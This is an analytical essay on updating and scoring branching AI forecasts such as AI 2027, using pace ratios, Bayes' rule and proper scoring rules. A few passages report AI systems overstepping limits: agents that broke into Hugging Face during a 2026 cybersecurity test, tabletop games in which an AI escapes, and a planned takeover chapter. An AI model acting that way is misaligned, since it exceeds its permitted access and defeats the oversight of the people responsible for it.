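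Leaving dates out of titles would be safer still. The group's default date for automated AI research moved by three years between *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, but someone who knows only the titles could reasonably think the group had pushed its forecast back by 13. The year in the second title is when superintelligence arrives if governments follow the group's advice.

Hamamoto's guide lists other mistakes that he corrected after rereading the scenario. He first gave 42 percent as Plan A's chance of success. The figure is Lifland's estimate of the chance of a great future *if* somebody attempts Plan A, and the authors think an attempt is unlikely. He had also called Plan S extreme, although the authors think it might be better than Plan A. Finally, he had described a fall in the employment rate to 12 percent as a rise in unemployment to 12 percent.

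Complete labels would prevent some of these errors. "42 percent chance of a great future if the US attempts Plan A from 2029 (Lifland's estimate)" is harder to misquote than a number in a column headed "great future". The plans' names could also be more consistent. Hamamoto notes that Plan C is "Burn the Lead" on the website but "The Slowdown" in the PDF, and Plan B is "Fight China" in one and "Sabotage" in the other. Readers may also take the letters as a ranking from best to worst and overlook the authors' sympathy for Plan S.

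A forecast can show the odds at the fork by making the thickness of each branch's line proportional to its probability, so a 40 percent branch is four times as thick as a 10 percent one. The diagram should include a line for futures that the forecast doesn't describe. A recommendation can put the odds in a supplement instead.

Before publication, authors can test the layout on a few people who haven't worked on the project. After reading for ten minutes, these people should be able to say when the authors expect the main milestone, which ending the authors think is more likely and what, if anything, the authors want governments to do. If several give the same wrong answer, the authors should revise the page those people read, since journalists will probably make the same mistake.

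## Updating the set as events depart from it

Events begin to depart from a branching forecast soon after publication, and the right response depends on the kind of departure. The table illustrates four kinds with the licensing example, in which an American company automates its programming in 2028 and the government then decides whether to license large training runs.

| What happens | What the authors should change |
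|---|---|
| The company automates its programming in 2027 or 2030 | The dates |
| A strong supporter of licensing becomes technology minister | The branch weights |
| A Chinese company automates its programming first | The trunk, and every later event that depends on it |
| Insurers refuse to cover large training runs, so companies stop them before the government acts | The list of parameters |

An event that hasn't happened by its forecast date may be late or may never happen, and for a while nobody can tell which. Authors can easily mistake one for the other.

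### Grading *AI 2027*

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) is the fullest attempt to measure such departures. In its method, forecasters write a detailed trajectory, wait, and check whether events are roughly on track. If they are, the forecasters estimate the *pace ratio*, which is the speed of actual progress divided by the speed the scenario described, and speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast to match. A ratio of 0.5 means that actual progress is half as fast as the scenario described.

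The group published its grades in February 2026, using data up to the end of 2025. It put overall progress on the numerical predictions at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, but the individual results varied widely:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Two versions of the prediction | 1.04 times the pace of one, 0.66 times the pace of the other |
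| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Largest training run | Substantial growth | Probably none larger than the run for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025 |

The time horizon has two grades because the group had shared a graph with an error. Progress was slower than the graph's curve, but slightly faster than a typical run of the model behind the scenario.

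The overall figure depends on how the forecasters average. Averaging by category, such as revenue or benchmarks, gives 58 to 66 percent. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. The group prefers to average by category because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, and it is less sure how capable AI will be with a given amount of computing power than how much computing power there will be. This is sensible, but readers should see both figures.

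In August 2026 AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 percent, and Kokotajlo used about 75 percent for his own forecast. The group had meanwhile dropped some older predictions from its list, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been among the slowest measures. Some of the apparent acceleration may come from that change, and grading the old list alongside the new one would have shown how much of it did.

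The August grading also found a large error that may have come from the choice of measure. The scenario had predicted that the public would pay more attention to AI, but the survey the group had chosen showed no increase. The group thought AI had obviously become more prominent and wondered whether it should have picked a different measure.

### Moving the dates

If events are happening in the expected order but at a different speed, authors can calculate new dates with

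new date = start + scenario interval / pace ratio.

AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* at the start of April 2025, and the scenario has an automated coder arriving 21 months later, at the start of 2027. At 75 percent of the scenario's pace, the coder would arrive after 28 months, in August 2027. At 60 percent, it would arrive after 35 months, in March 2028. The group's full range is 70 to 90 percent, which gives October 2027 at the slow end and March 2027 at the fast end.

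The choice of average matters about as much. The lowest figure from the February grading, 58 percent, gives a date of April 2028, and the highest, 84 percent, gives May 2027. Authors also need to say exactly which event they are moving. The model run the group used for grading reaches the superhuman coder, a slightly harder milestone, in March 2027. Using the 23 months to that milestone instead of 21 would move the 75 percent date from August to October.

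The formula lengthens durations as well as delaying events. In *AI 2027*, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence lasts through 2027. At 65 percent of that pace, it would last about 18 months, from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group also ran its newer model, which allows for slower growth in computing power and staff, and got a takeoff from mid-2028 to mid-2030. The ratio of past progress to predicted progress is only a starting point, because the causes of progress may change.

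They may also change in the other direction. A constant ratio can't represent an acceleration like the one METR estimated at Anthropic.

### A slow pace or a late start

A low ratio can result from a wrong starting estimate rather than slow progress. AI Futures Project explained in reply to a reader that it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. By late 2025 the speed-up had reached roughly the level the group had originally assumed for the start of the year, so AI seemed to have made almost no progress even though it had improved. The group accepted that this arguably made the grade too harsh.

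The distinction affects the forecast, because a fixed delay and a slow pace lead to different dates. Suppose reality follows *AI 2027* exactly, but three months late. After *t* months, it has covered *t* − 3 months of the scenario, so the measured ratio is

(*t* − 3) / *t*.

If events ran a fixed three months behind the scenario, the ratio of progress through the scenario to time elapsed would be 67 percent at the end of 2025, nine months after publication. By mid-August 2026 it would be 82 percent, even though progress had not sped up. Both figures are close to the group's estimates. With that delay, the automated coder would arrive in April 2027, whereas at a constant 75 percent of the scenario's pace it would arrive in August 2027.

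Authors can reduce this problem by measuring the most recent period separately. If the grades of 65 and 75 percent measure all progress since publication, events had covered 5.9 months of the scenario by the end of 2025 and 12.4 months by mid-August 2026. That is 6.5 months of scenario progress in 7.5 months, a recent pace of 87 percent. At that pace, the remaining 8.6 months of the scenario would take 9.9 months and end in June 2027. This estimate is rough because the list of predictions changed, but it shows why authors should publish the grade for each period as well as the total.

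### When trends run at different speeds

By 2026 the gap between revenue and valuation had widened, with revenue ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario and valuation still well behind it. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion in 2026. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. In September it cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

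A single ratio would delay events that depend on revenue, such as spending on data centres, even though revenue is ahead of schedule. It would be better to calculate a separate ratio for each trend and apply it only to the events that trend causes. If an event needs two trends to each reach a certain level, it happens when the second one gets there. For example, if office AI becomes capable enough in March 2028 but companies can't afford to run it widely until September, widespread use starts in September.

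Some events in a scenario can't be moved to a later date without rewriting the scene. The committee vote in *AI 2027* takes place in October 2027, 30 months after publication. If events ran at 75 percent of the scenario's pace, the vote would happen in August 2028, during a presidential campaign. At 65 percent, it would happen in February 2029, just after the next president takes office. The committee might then have different members, advised by people who had spent the election campaign arguing about AI.

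In a discussion under the post *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, a member of the *AI 2027* team said that a scenario with longer timelines would be the team's best guess about a world in which AI took longer to arrive, rather than the original plot stretched out.

### Reweighting the branches

When an event is more likely on some branches than on others, authors should change the weights. Bayes' rule gives the new weight of each branch *i* after an indicator *E*:

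P(*i* | *E*) = P(*i*) × P(*E* | *i*) / Σ P(*j*) × P(*E* | *j*).

The sum runs over all branches *j*. In an invented example, an author gives a race a 50 percent chance, domestic regulation 30 percent and a treaty between the United States and China 20 percent. The indicator is whether the two governments exchange lists of their largest data centres by the end of 2027. The author puts the chance of this at 20 percent on the race branch, 50 percent on the domestic regulation branch and 80 percent on the treaty branch.

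| Branch | Old weight | Chance of an exchange | Weight × chance | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 0.2 | 0.10 | 24% |
| Domestic regulation | 30% | 0.5 | 0.15 | 37% |
| Treaty | 20% | 0.8 | 0.16 | 39% |

The products add up to 0.41, and dividing each by 0.41 gives the new weights. The treaty branch goes from least likely to most likely, though its probability is still below 50%.

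If the deadline passes without an exchange, the author should use the chances of no exchange, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, which give new weights of 68, 25 and 7 percent. A deadline makes this kind of evidence harder to overlook. Authors who update only in response to the news will miss it, because news reports rarely mention that something hasn't happened.

Suppose the exchange takes place and the American government also funds technology to inspect data centres. If the funding has the same three likelihoods, and the exchange makes it no more or less likely within any branch, the author can apply the rule again, and the weights become 9, 34 and 57 percent.

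The second update would be a mistake if the new evidence were just another newspaper report of the exchange. Once the exchange has happened, a second report is almost certain on every branch, so its likelihood is close to 1 on all three and the weights should stay at 24, 37 and 39 percent. Counting it as independent evidence would wrongly raise the treaty's weight from 39 to 57 percent.

Most pairs of indicators are partly related. If governments that have exchanged lists usually fund inspections too, the probability of funding given an exchange might be 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9 in the three branches. The weights would then be 19, 36 and 45 percent. Authors should estimate how likely each new indicator is given both the branch and the evidence already used.

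In September 2026, the United States announced a channel for communicating with China about AI incidents, as Axios reported, and China published its own account the next day. The Chinese statement adds some evidence because it confirms that both governments acknowledge an agreement, but an author who had already updated on the American announcement should update much less on the Chinese one.

Forecasts from different methods can overlap in the same way. In August, Kokotajlo was struck that three methods of predicting the automated coder gave almost the same date, and that grading *AI 2027* gave a similar one. He became slightly more confident and moved his date one month earlier because of the grading. A small change seems right, since AI Futures Project admits that its forecasters may have unconsciously chosen parameter values that confirmed their existing views, and the speed-up from AI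 is an input to both the grading and one of the three methods.

Authors should choose indicators and write down the likelihoods before events occur, because afterwards it's tempting to decide that a favourite branch predicted them. AI Futures Project has done part of this. After its April 2026 update, it told a reader that a clearly superexponential trend in METR's measurements would make it expect AI much sooner. It also named studies of how much AI speeds up programmers as a potentially better source of evidence. If it had also attached probabilities to these results in advance, readers could have calculated how far the forecast should move.

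### Rewriting the trunk

Changing the branches' probabilities doesn't help when events contradict something all the branches share. In *AI 2027*, China's leader begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 and brings together almost half of the country's AI computing power for one group of companies. In August 2026 AI Futures Project judged that this hadn't happened, though it said it wasn't expert on China. Other details had held up better, such as the gap between Chinese models and the best American ones, which was about seven months, compared with six in the scenario.

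Before rewriting, the authors should check whether the event is just late. At 75 percent of the scenario's pace, an event due in July 2026 would happen in December 2026, and at 65 percent in March 2027. Its absence in August was therefore weak evidence against the trunk. But authors could keep saying that an event is late, so they should decide in advance when they will count it as a miss.

If China has not concentrated its resources by the forecast date, the authors need to trace what depends on that event. In the scenario, it helps China stay close behind the American company, and that pressure makes the committee reluctant to slow down. The authors could keep the race close for another reason, such as open-weight models that spread techniques quickly. Otherwise they would have to give the committee more time, which would change both endings. An author who keeps a list of the causes of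 each major event can find what depends on a missed event without rereading the whole story.

Smaller errors can also affect the plot. The scenario put OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind it, but the February grading estimated the leading American company's actual lead at two months at most. AI Futures Project also agreed with a reader who said that companies now seemed to release their best models within about a month, whereas the scenario had led him to expect months of secret use. A small committee can't decide the future of AI if several companies have similar systems and the public is already using them, so an updated trunk would need more decision-makers.

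### The British revision

The British government had to revise a whole set of scenarios. Officials and experts quickly prepared the first edition of the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) for the international AI Safety Summit of November 2023. It warned that parts might soon become outdated.

For the second edition, the office reviewed the uncertainties behind the first and broadly kept them. It separated job losses from adoption, moved constraints such as data and computing power into the capability category, and renamed several categories. It then rewrote all the evidence and the five stories based on these uncertainties.

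Both editions score their scenarios from 1 to 5, so each old scenario can be matched to its nearest successor. The distance in the table is the sum of the differences on the five uncertainties the editions share, and it can range from 0 to 20.

| 2023 scenario | Closest 2026 scenario | Distance | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | 2 | Capability from 3 to 1 |
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | 3 | Access from 1 to 3 |
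| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Transformation Economy | 3 | Capability from 5 to 3 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | 4 | Adoption from 3 to 5 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Take-Off | 5 | Access from 5 to 2 |

"Wild West" and "Open Frontier" have the same scores for everything except capability. The office updated its scales, and a capability score of 1 now describes systems that outperform people at a minority of cognitive tasks, so the difference doesn't mean the office now expects weaker AI. Scores from different editions are comparable only if the ends of the scale stay the same, so the distances between them are a rough guide to which stories resemble each other.

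"Augmented Growth" has no close predecessor in the first edition. The nearest scenario is 8 points away, mostly because none scored above 3 for international cooperation. The first edition deliberately left out largely favourable futures because it was meant to confront officials with problems. The second is meant to balance risks and opportunities. This change reflects what the office wanted from its scenarios more than new evidence about AI.

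A table like this would be useful in any new edition. A department that had tested a policy against "Knife's Edge" could see that "Transformation Economy" is probably the closest replacement and check only what had changed. It would also know that it had never tested the policy against a future like "Augmented Growth".

The Centre for Future Generations had to change its scenarios before publishing them. Outside experts gave structured feedback in November 2024, and the centre reports that it incorporated later developments without another such round. These included the DeepSeek release, which led to the new "Take-off" ending. This was understandable given the deadline, but it meant that the newest branch had the least review. The centre could label such additions as provisional so that readers know this, and experts could review them for the next edition.

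### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI later paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. In September, after further incidents, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models until it had better safeguards.

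None of the main scenario sets describes quite this sequence. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* includes no training pause in 2025 or 2026. In Plan C of *AI 2040*, the leading company pauses briefly, but only after 2029 and after talks with China have failed. The Centre for Future Generations' "Diplomacy" scenario comes closer, with a major AI incident in 2027 or 2028 that leads to a marked slowdown in the growth of training runs.

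The centre had also considered a parameter that closely matches these events: whether a leading company would cross a danger threshold in its own safety policy without the required protections, which should in theory force it to pause. The centre dropped the parameter as upstream, partly because it wasn't sure whether the company would find a way to continue. That uncertainty now looks like a good reason to have kept it. The AI Futures Project's tabletop games also came close to these events, since players several times closed data centres after an AI escaped. Authors who need a new branch quickly should first look through the parameters and game results they have already rejected.

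Only some pauses need a new branch. A two-week pause that stops all progress delays later events by two weeks, which hardly matters in a scenario covering several years. A six-month pause could change which company leads and give a government time to legislate. An author could therefore add a parameter for whether, before anyone builds an automated coder, an incident caused by a company's own AI stops that company from training frontier models for at least three months.

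Bayes' rule can help authors notice that a parameter is missing, as long as they have kept some probability for futures they didn't write. Suppose three written branches have weights of 45, 27 and 18 percent, and "something else" has 10. An event occurs that had only a 2 or 3 percent chance on the written branches but a 20 percent chance in the other futures:

| Branch | Old weight | Chance of the event | New weight |
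|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 45% | 0.02 | 22% |
| Domestic regulation | 27% | 0.03 | 20% |
| Treaty | 18% | 0.02 | 9% |
| Something else | 10% | 0.20 | 49% |

Almost half the probability now falls on futures that none of the written branches describe. An author who had left out the last row would get weights of 43, 39 and 17 percent for the three written branches and might conclude that little had changed.

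Pauses also complicate the pace ratio. In August, AI Futures Project clarified that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Its forecasters had sometimes assumed otherwise before then. Under this assumption, a government-ordered pause wouldn't change the forecast, but it would lower the measured pace of real progress. Authors who use such forecasts to date their branches should add the expected length of any pause, and anyone grading the scenario should report how much of a delay was deliberate.

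### Deciding when to reassess

Authors who updated their scenarios whenever something surprising happened would tend to react to dramatic news and overlook gradual change. Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing triggers for reassessment in advance. They suggest that planners revise scenarios with long timelines if AI independently completes software projects lasting several weeks or substantially automates more than half of AI research.

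The software trigger may be close. A two-week project takes about 80 working hours, and METR measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours in March 2026. Going from 16 to 80 hours takes 2.3 doublings, which at four months each would take until about the end of 2026. But this is for a 50 percent success rate. Reaching 80 hours at an 80 percent success rate would take longer, so the trigger should state which rate it uses.

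The trigger for automated research needs even more definition. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May. In September, Reuters reported the company's estimate that Claude "leads" about a quarter of the work on its next models. Anthropic had passed the threshold by the spring if code counts as research, but was only halfway to it if AI has to lead the work. Both figures are the company's own, so forecasters should also specify who does the measuring.

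Sarma and colleagues warn against treating indicators as trip wires that set off a fixed policy response. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests designed to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. People dispute what such milestones mean, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. Planners can still use triggers for reassessment, because these don't commit them to a particular response.

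For a branching forecast, a useful trigger would specify the measurement, the threshold and what the authors will review. For example, they might commit to recalculating the trunk's dates within a month if an independent evaluator measures an 80-hour time horizon at 80 percent success, and to reviewing the weights on the branches if the United States and China sign a binding limit on training. They should also schedule regular reviews to catch developments that nobody thought to measure. The RAND researchers consider annual assessments too slow if transformative AI could arrive in the late 2020s. Checking the indicators every three months and rewriting the stories only when necessary would be manageable.

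### Keeping the old versions

Updating a forecast shouldn't erase the original prediction. *AI 2027* is a good example in one respect. The AI Futures Project dated its later note about the most likely year and linked to its newer forecasts, so readers can tell what was added later.

The time horizon prediction has two grades, a pace of 66 percent against the original graph and 104 percent against the corrected one. Someone grading the prediction has to know which curve the authors published, which one their model supported and when they found the error. If the authors had simply replaced the graph, nobody could have discovered the 66 percent figure. The best approach is to keep the first version unchanged, errors included, and publish the correction beside it with a date.

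Each edition of the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes predictions for the following year and grades the previous ones. A public scorecard lists every prediction with its result. Up to 2026, the report had graded 69 forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A branching forecast is harder to score formally, but forecasters can keep the same kind of record for it.

Each new version of a branching forecast should have a number, a publication date and the date of its latest evidence. Both dates matter because the evidence can end before publication. The February grading of *AI 2027*, for example, left out models released in the first weeks of 2026 because its data ended in December. Authors should also list what they changed and why, separating new dates, new weights, changes to the trunk and new parameters. If the probability of a treaty rose from 20 to 39 percent,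 readers could then see whether the author had learned something about diplomacy or only changed the definition of "treaty".

A frozen version still needs a label explaining how to use it now, or people may keep using it as they did before. This happened in climate science with RCP8.5, the high-emissions pathway often presented as "business as usual", in which the world burns far more coal during this century. Cheaper renewable energy and new climate policies made that increasingly unlikely, but many researchers went on using the pathway because a large library of model runs already used it and strong warming makes effects easier to detect.

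Experts also disagreed about whether emissions had left the pathway. In *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020), Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy found that total emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1 percent of the pathway's total. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended on uncertain land-use emissions, and that fossil fuel emissions were already below the pathway. The total can stay close to a scenario for years after the annual rate has fallen below it, because earlier emissions still count. A pace ratio measured from the date of publication has the same weakness.

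In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change described the likelihood of high-emission scenarios as low, but still used one in its projections. That is reasonable for a stress test. A city designing a sea wall may want to know what happens in a very bad case, as long as nobody presents that case as the forecast. AI scenario writers could likewise keep a branch online after events have made it unlikely, and state at the top its new weight, the date of that weight and what the branch is still useful for.

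## Scoring a forecast when only one branch happens

Readers can check only a small part of a branching forecast against what happens, even if its authors dated it and left it unchanged. A tree with five successive yes-or-no branch points needs one probability at the first, two at the next (one for each earlier answer), then four, eight and 16, which makes 31 conditional forecasts. Only one path through the tree happens, so five of these forecasts are resolved. The other 26 are never tested, and they may include the figure a government most wanted.

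Forecasters also have little reason to be careful about unlikely branches. If events have a 2 percent chance of reaching a branch point, a careless probability there will affect the score one time in 50. Conditional markets have the same weakness.

Five results are too few to judge a forecaster by. Suppose a forecaster gives the likelier answer 70 percent each time, and 70 percent is the correct probability. There is a 17 percent chance that the likelier answer comes up all five times and a 16 percent chance that it comes up two times or fewer, so an excellent forecaster can easily look much better or worse than they are.

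### Rules that reward honesty

A *scoring rule* turns a probability and an outcome into a number. It is *proper* if forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they believe, and *strictly proper* if they expect any other report to do worse. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, review the mathematics and trace the two most familiar strictly proper rules to papers from the early 1950s:

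Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

logarithmic score = ln(probability given to what happened)

Here *p* is the probability of the event, and *y* is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. A Brier score is a penalty, so lower is better. A logarithmic score is zero at best and otherwise negative.

A forecaster who believes an event is 70 percent likely and reports 70 percent expects a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 90 percent raises the expected penalty to 0.25. If the penalty were the distance between the forecast *p* and the outcome *y*, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 70 percent but only 0.30 for reporting 100 percent, so that rule would reward exaggeration.

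Counting hits and misses is a proper scoring rule, but not a strictly proper one. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that the count gives the same score to all forecasts on the same side of the cutoff. With a cutoff of 50 percent, a forecaster who says 51 percent gets the same credit as one who says 99 percent.

### Scoring a whole path

In this invented example, events have passed three branch points:

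| What happened | Probability the author gave it | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI automated programming by the end of 2028 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.25 |
| The government then required licences | 0.7 | −0.36 | 0.09 |
| Companies then moved training abroad | 0.4 | −0.92 | 0.36 |
| **Total** | | **−1.97** | **0.70** |

The joint probability of the path is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.14, and its logarithm is also −1.97, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) describes the total as a measure of how likely all the outcomes were together, assuming they are independent. A tree doesn't need that assumption, because each probability is conditional on the earlier events.

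Authors could change their Brier score, but not their logarithmic score, by dividing the same story into questions differently. Scoring the path as a single event with a probability of 0.14 gives a Brier score of 0.86², or 0.74, instead of the 0.70 from scoring each question separately. Merging only the first two questions into one with a probability of 0.35 would give a Brier total of 0.78, while the logarithmic score would still be −1.97.

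The three branch points produce eight possible paths. A Brier score that covers all eight also depends on how the author divided the remaining 86 percent among the seven paths that didn't happen. The score is 0.85 if the author divided it equally and 1.48 if the author gave it all to one path. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the path that happened. With more than two possible outcomes, it is essentially the only proper scoring rule with this property, a result that *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) credits to Bernardo in 1979.

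Logarithmic scores also fit well with Bayes' rule. If a rival had given the same path a probability of 0.07, half as much, a reader who trusted the two forecasters equally beforehand should now favour the first by two to one. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) proves that no other strictly proper rule lets evidence multiply along a sequence in this way. The evidence builds up slowly, though. Suppose one forecaster correctly says 70 percent every time and another always says 50. After five questions, the evidence favours the better forecaster by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, and reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 36 questions.

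The main objection to the logarithmic score is that it gives an infinite penalty to an author who assigned no probability to something that happens, whereas a Brier score for one yes-or-no question can't exceed 1. The logarithmic score also penalizes overconfidence more than caution. If an event's true probability is 70 percent, forecasts of 50 and 90 percent have the same expected Brier score, but the forecast of 50 percent has a better logarithmic score on average. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves a more general version of this result. Such severity suits forecasts of catastrophe, where wrongly ruling something out can do great harm. It is another reason to keep some probability for futures that no scenario describes.

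### Why a large set always seems to contain the answer

Suppose a forecast has ten endings, each with an independent 10 percent chance of resembling the real future closely enough to impress readers. The probability that at least one will seem right is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. The forecasters can then point to that ending and ignore the other nine. This is easier if the endings are vague, or if a future that combines several of them counts as a match.

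Assigning a probability to each ending removes most of the advantage of publishing several. If the ending that matches events had a weight of 10 percent, its logarithmic score is −2.30, the same as anyone would get by dividing the probability equally among ten endings. The authors deserve credit only if they gave that ending more than 10 percent. A weight of 30 percent scores −1.20, while a weight of 2 percent scores −3.91, so authors who described the right future but thought it very unlikely do worse than equal weights.

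Authors also need to decide in advance how they will judge what happened. One reader asked the AI Futures Project when two of the fictional models in *AI 2027* were supposed to come out, because a widely shared graph and the text seemed to give different dates. The group also had to explain that the scenario describes continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its release, in early 2027, so it hadn't predicted that this would arrive by the end of 2025. A table of claims and deadlines would have prevented both misunderstandings.

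Scoring a forecast also requires deciding in advance how large an error is acceptable. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted that AI revenue would reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. According to *How did Leopold do*, the best figure was $60 billion, which made this his clearest miss, but a reader disputed that. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) instead names his prediction that open-source models would fade as the clearest miss. It also lists the evidence that would reverse each verdict, which is good practice, though such a list would have been better when the essay came out.

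Scorers also have to choose how to combine the results into one grade. The blog Second Thoughts notes that *AI 2027*'s overall pace of 65 percent included a figure of only 17 percent for how much AI was speeding up work.

Finally, a score needs a baseline. The State of AI Report argues that a coin flip is the wrong baseline for its own predictions, since most concern unusual events, and someone who always predicted that nothing unusual would happen would score well without being informative. Suppose events of a certain kind happen 10 percent of the time, and a forecaster gives one of them 40 percent. Compared with a baseline of 10 percent, the forecaster gains 1.39 points if it happens and loses 0.41 if it doesn't. Such forecasts beat the baseline on average if more than about 23 percent of the events happen, so they can be useful even when three out of four of the events don't happen.

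### A confident story against a spread of branches

Two authors forecast the same three yes-or-no events. The confident author publishes one story and gives each of its steps a 90 percent chance. The cautious author publishes eight short branches, one for each combination of answers, and gives each step of the confident author's story 60 percent. For simplicity, neither author's probabilities depend on earlier answers, so the confident author gives the complete story 73 percent and the cautious author gives it 22 percent. The baseline gives every answer 50 percent.

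| Steps that came true | Confident: log score | Cautious: log score | Baseline: log score | Confident: Brier total | Cautious: Brier total | Baseline: Brier total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.32 | −1.53 | −2.08 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| 2 | −2.51 | −1.94 | −2.08 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 1 | −4.71 | −2.34 | −2.08 | 1.63 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 0 | −6.91 | −2.75 | −2.08 | 2.43 | 1.08 | 0.75 |

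If two of the three steps come true, readers will probably remember the confident story as mostly right, but its author scores worse than a coin flip on both measures. The cautious author scores better than a coin flip, though people are unlikely to quote a forecast with eight branches. If all three steps come true, the confident author wins easily. On average, the logarithmic score favours the confident author only if the true probability of each step is above 77 percent.

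### Grading "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay is the best available test of the method behind *AI 2027*, because most of its deadlines have passed. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gives the popular verdict, "He got it all right", but then lists exceptions. The essay predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports in 2024 and that AI would master the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. The wave of AI propaganda it predicted didn't arrive.

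*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) is a more systematic attempt. The grader listed everything in the sections on 2022 to 2024 that could reasonably count as a meaningful prediction, and spent about an hour marking each one right, wrong or ambiguous, mostly by intuition.

| Year described | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
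| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| **Total** | **19** | **9** | **7** |

The share marked right falls from 78 percent for 2022 to 44 percent for 2024, as expected when each year's story builds on the last. The published totals for the last two columns, 8 and 6, don't match the rows. The grader also reports an average of 1.43 on a scale from 0 to 2, but the rows average 1.34. These errors hardly affect the verdict, but they show how informal the exercise was.

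The grading wasn't fully independent either, because the grader changed several marks after comments from Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors on *AI 2027*. Lifland didn't review every prediction carefully or endorse every mark, though.

The count of 35 depends on how the grader divided the text. The grader counted "The hype is building" as one prediction, and did the same with a sentence that covered the size, cost, training time and share of Nvidia's chips of the largest models of 2023. When the grader used an AI model, o3-mini, to extract predictions from the essay, it found two that the grader had missed, but merged separate claims and overlooked others. If two people listed the claims independently before looking up the results, comparing their lists would show how much the total depends on who is counting.

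Many of the claims also depend on one another. Two of the three predictions the grader found most impressive were that companies wouldn't train substantially larger models in 2024 and that the largest training run would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The second follows partly from the first, so they are closer to one success than two.

Counting related claims separately can inflate a forecaster's record. Suppose someone guesses at ten claims, each with an even chance of being right. If the claims are independent, the chance of getting at least eight right is 5.5 percent. If five of them follow from one assumption, so that they are all right or all wrong together, the chance rises to 25 percent. A logarithmic score based on conditional probabilities corrects for this, because a claim that is nearly certain given the earlier ones adds almost nothing to the score.

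Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* conditionally, taking each year's events as given before writing the next. Its original 2021 title called it "Daniel's median future", but the essay gives no probabilities for its events, so no one can calculate a proper score for it or measure his calibration.

Graders can also disagree about the same claim. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) reviews the essay with Kokotajlo and counts the prediction that there would be no larger models in 2024 as wrong, because companies did train some. For the related claim about computing power, the original grader first cited a model trained with 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, about a fourteenth of the prediction, then switched to one at 3 × 10²⁵ that a reader suggested. But the prediction was about the largest run of the year, so a fixed rule would have used that run regardless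 of how well it matched.

Kokotajlo told Collier that his predictions about chip factories were too imprecise to judge properly, and that he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years. He was also right about one outcome for partly the wrong reason. AI agents that use computers did appear in 2025, but companies trained them on mathematics, coding and web research rather than on the games, such as Diplomacy, that he had predicted. This matters for a branching forecast because a government relying on his prediction to slow the development of agents would have watched the wrong research.

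The grader compares Kokotajlo's average of 1.43 with 0.82 for the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, but admits that this is unfair because Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average. Kokotajlo proposed a better comparison in the essay, asking anyone who criticised him with hindsight to produce an equally detailed story they had written in 2021. That would be a fair contest, but people remember his essay partly because it did well. Grading every story from the workshop he wrote it for would help separate skill from luck.

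The essay's success is also weaker evidence for Kokotajlo's later forecasts than it seems. In a note added afterwards, he wrote that many readers who expected transformative AI to take more than 20 years had probably found the story about right. If people with short and long timelines both considered these events likely, the fact that they happened doesn't favor either view of what follows. He argues that those readers missed how close the story's AI was to automating AI research. But the published forecast did not include the part that would have separated the two views most clearly, an unfinished chapter in which AI takes over in 2027.

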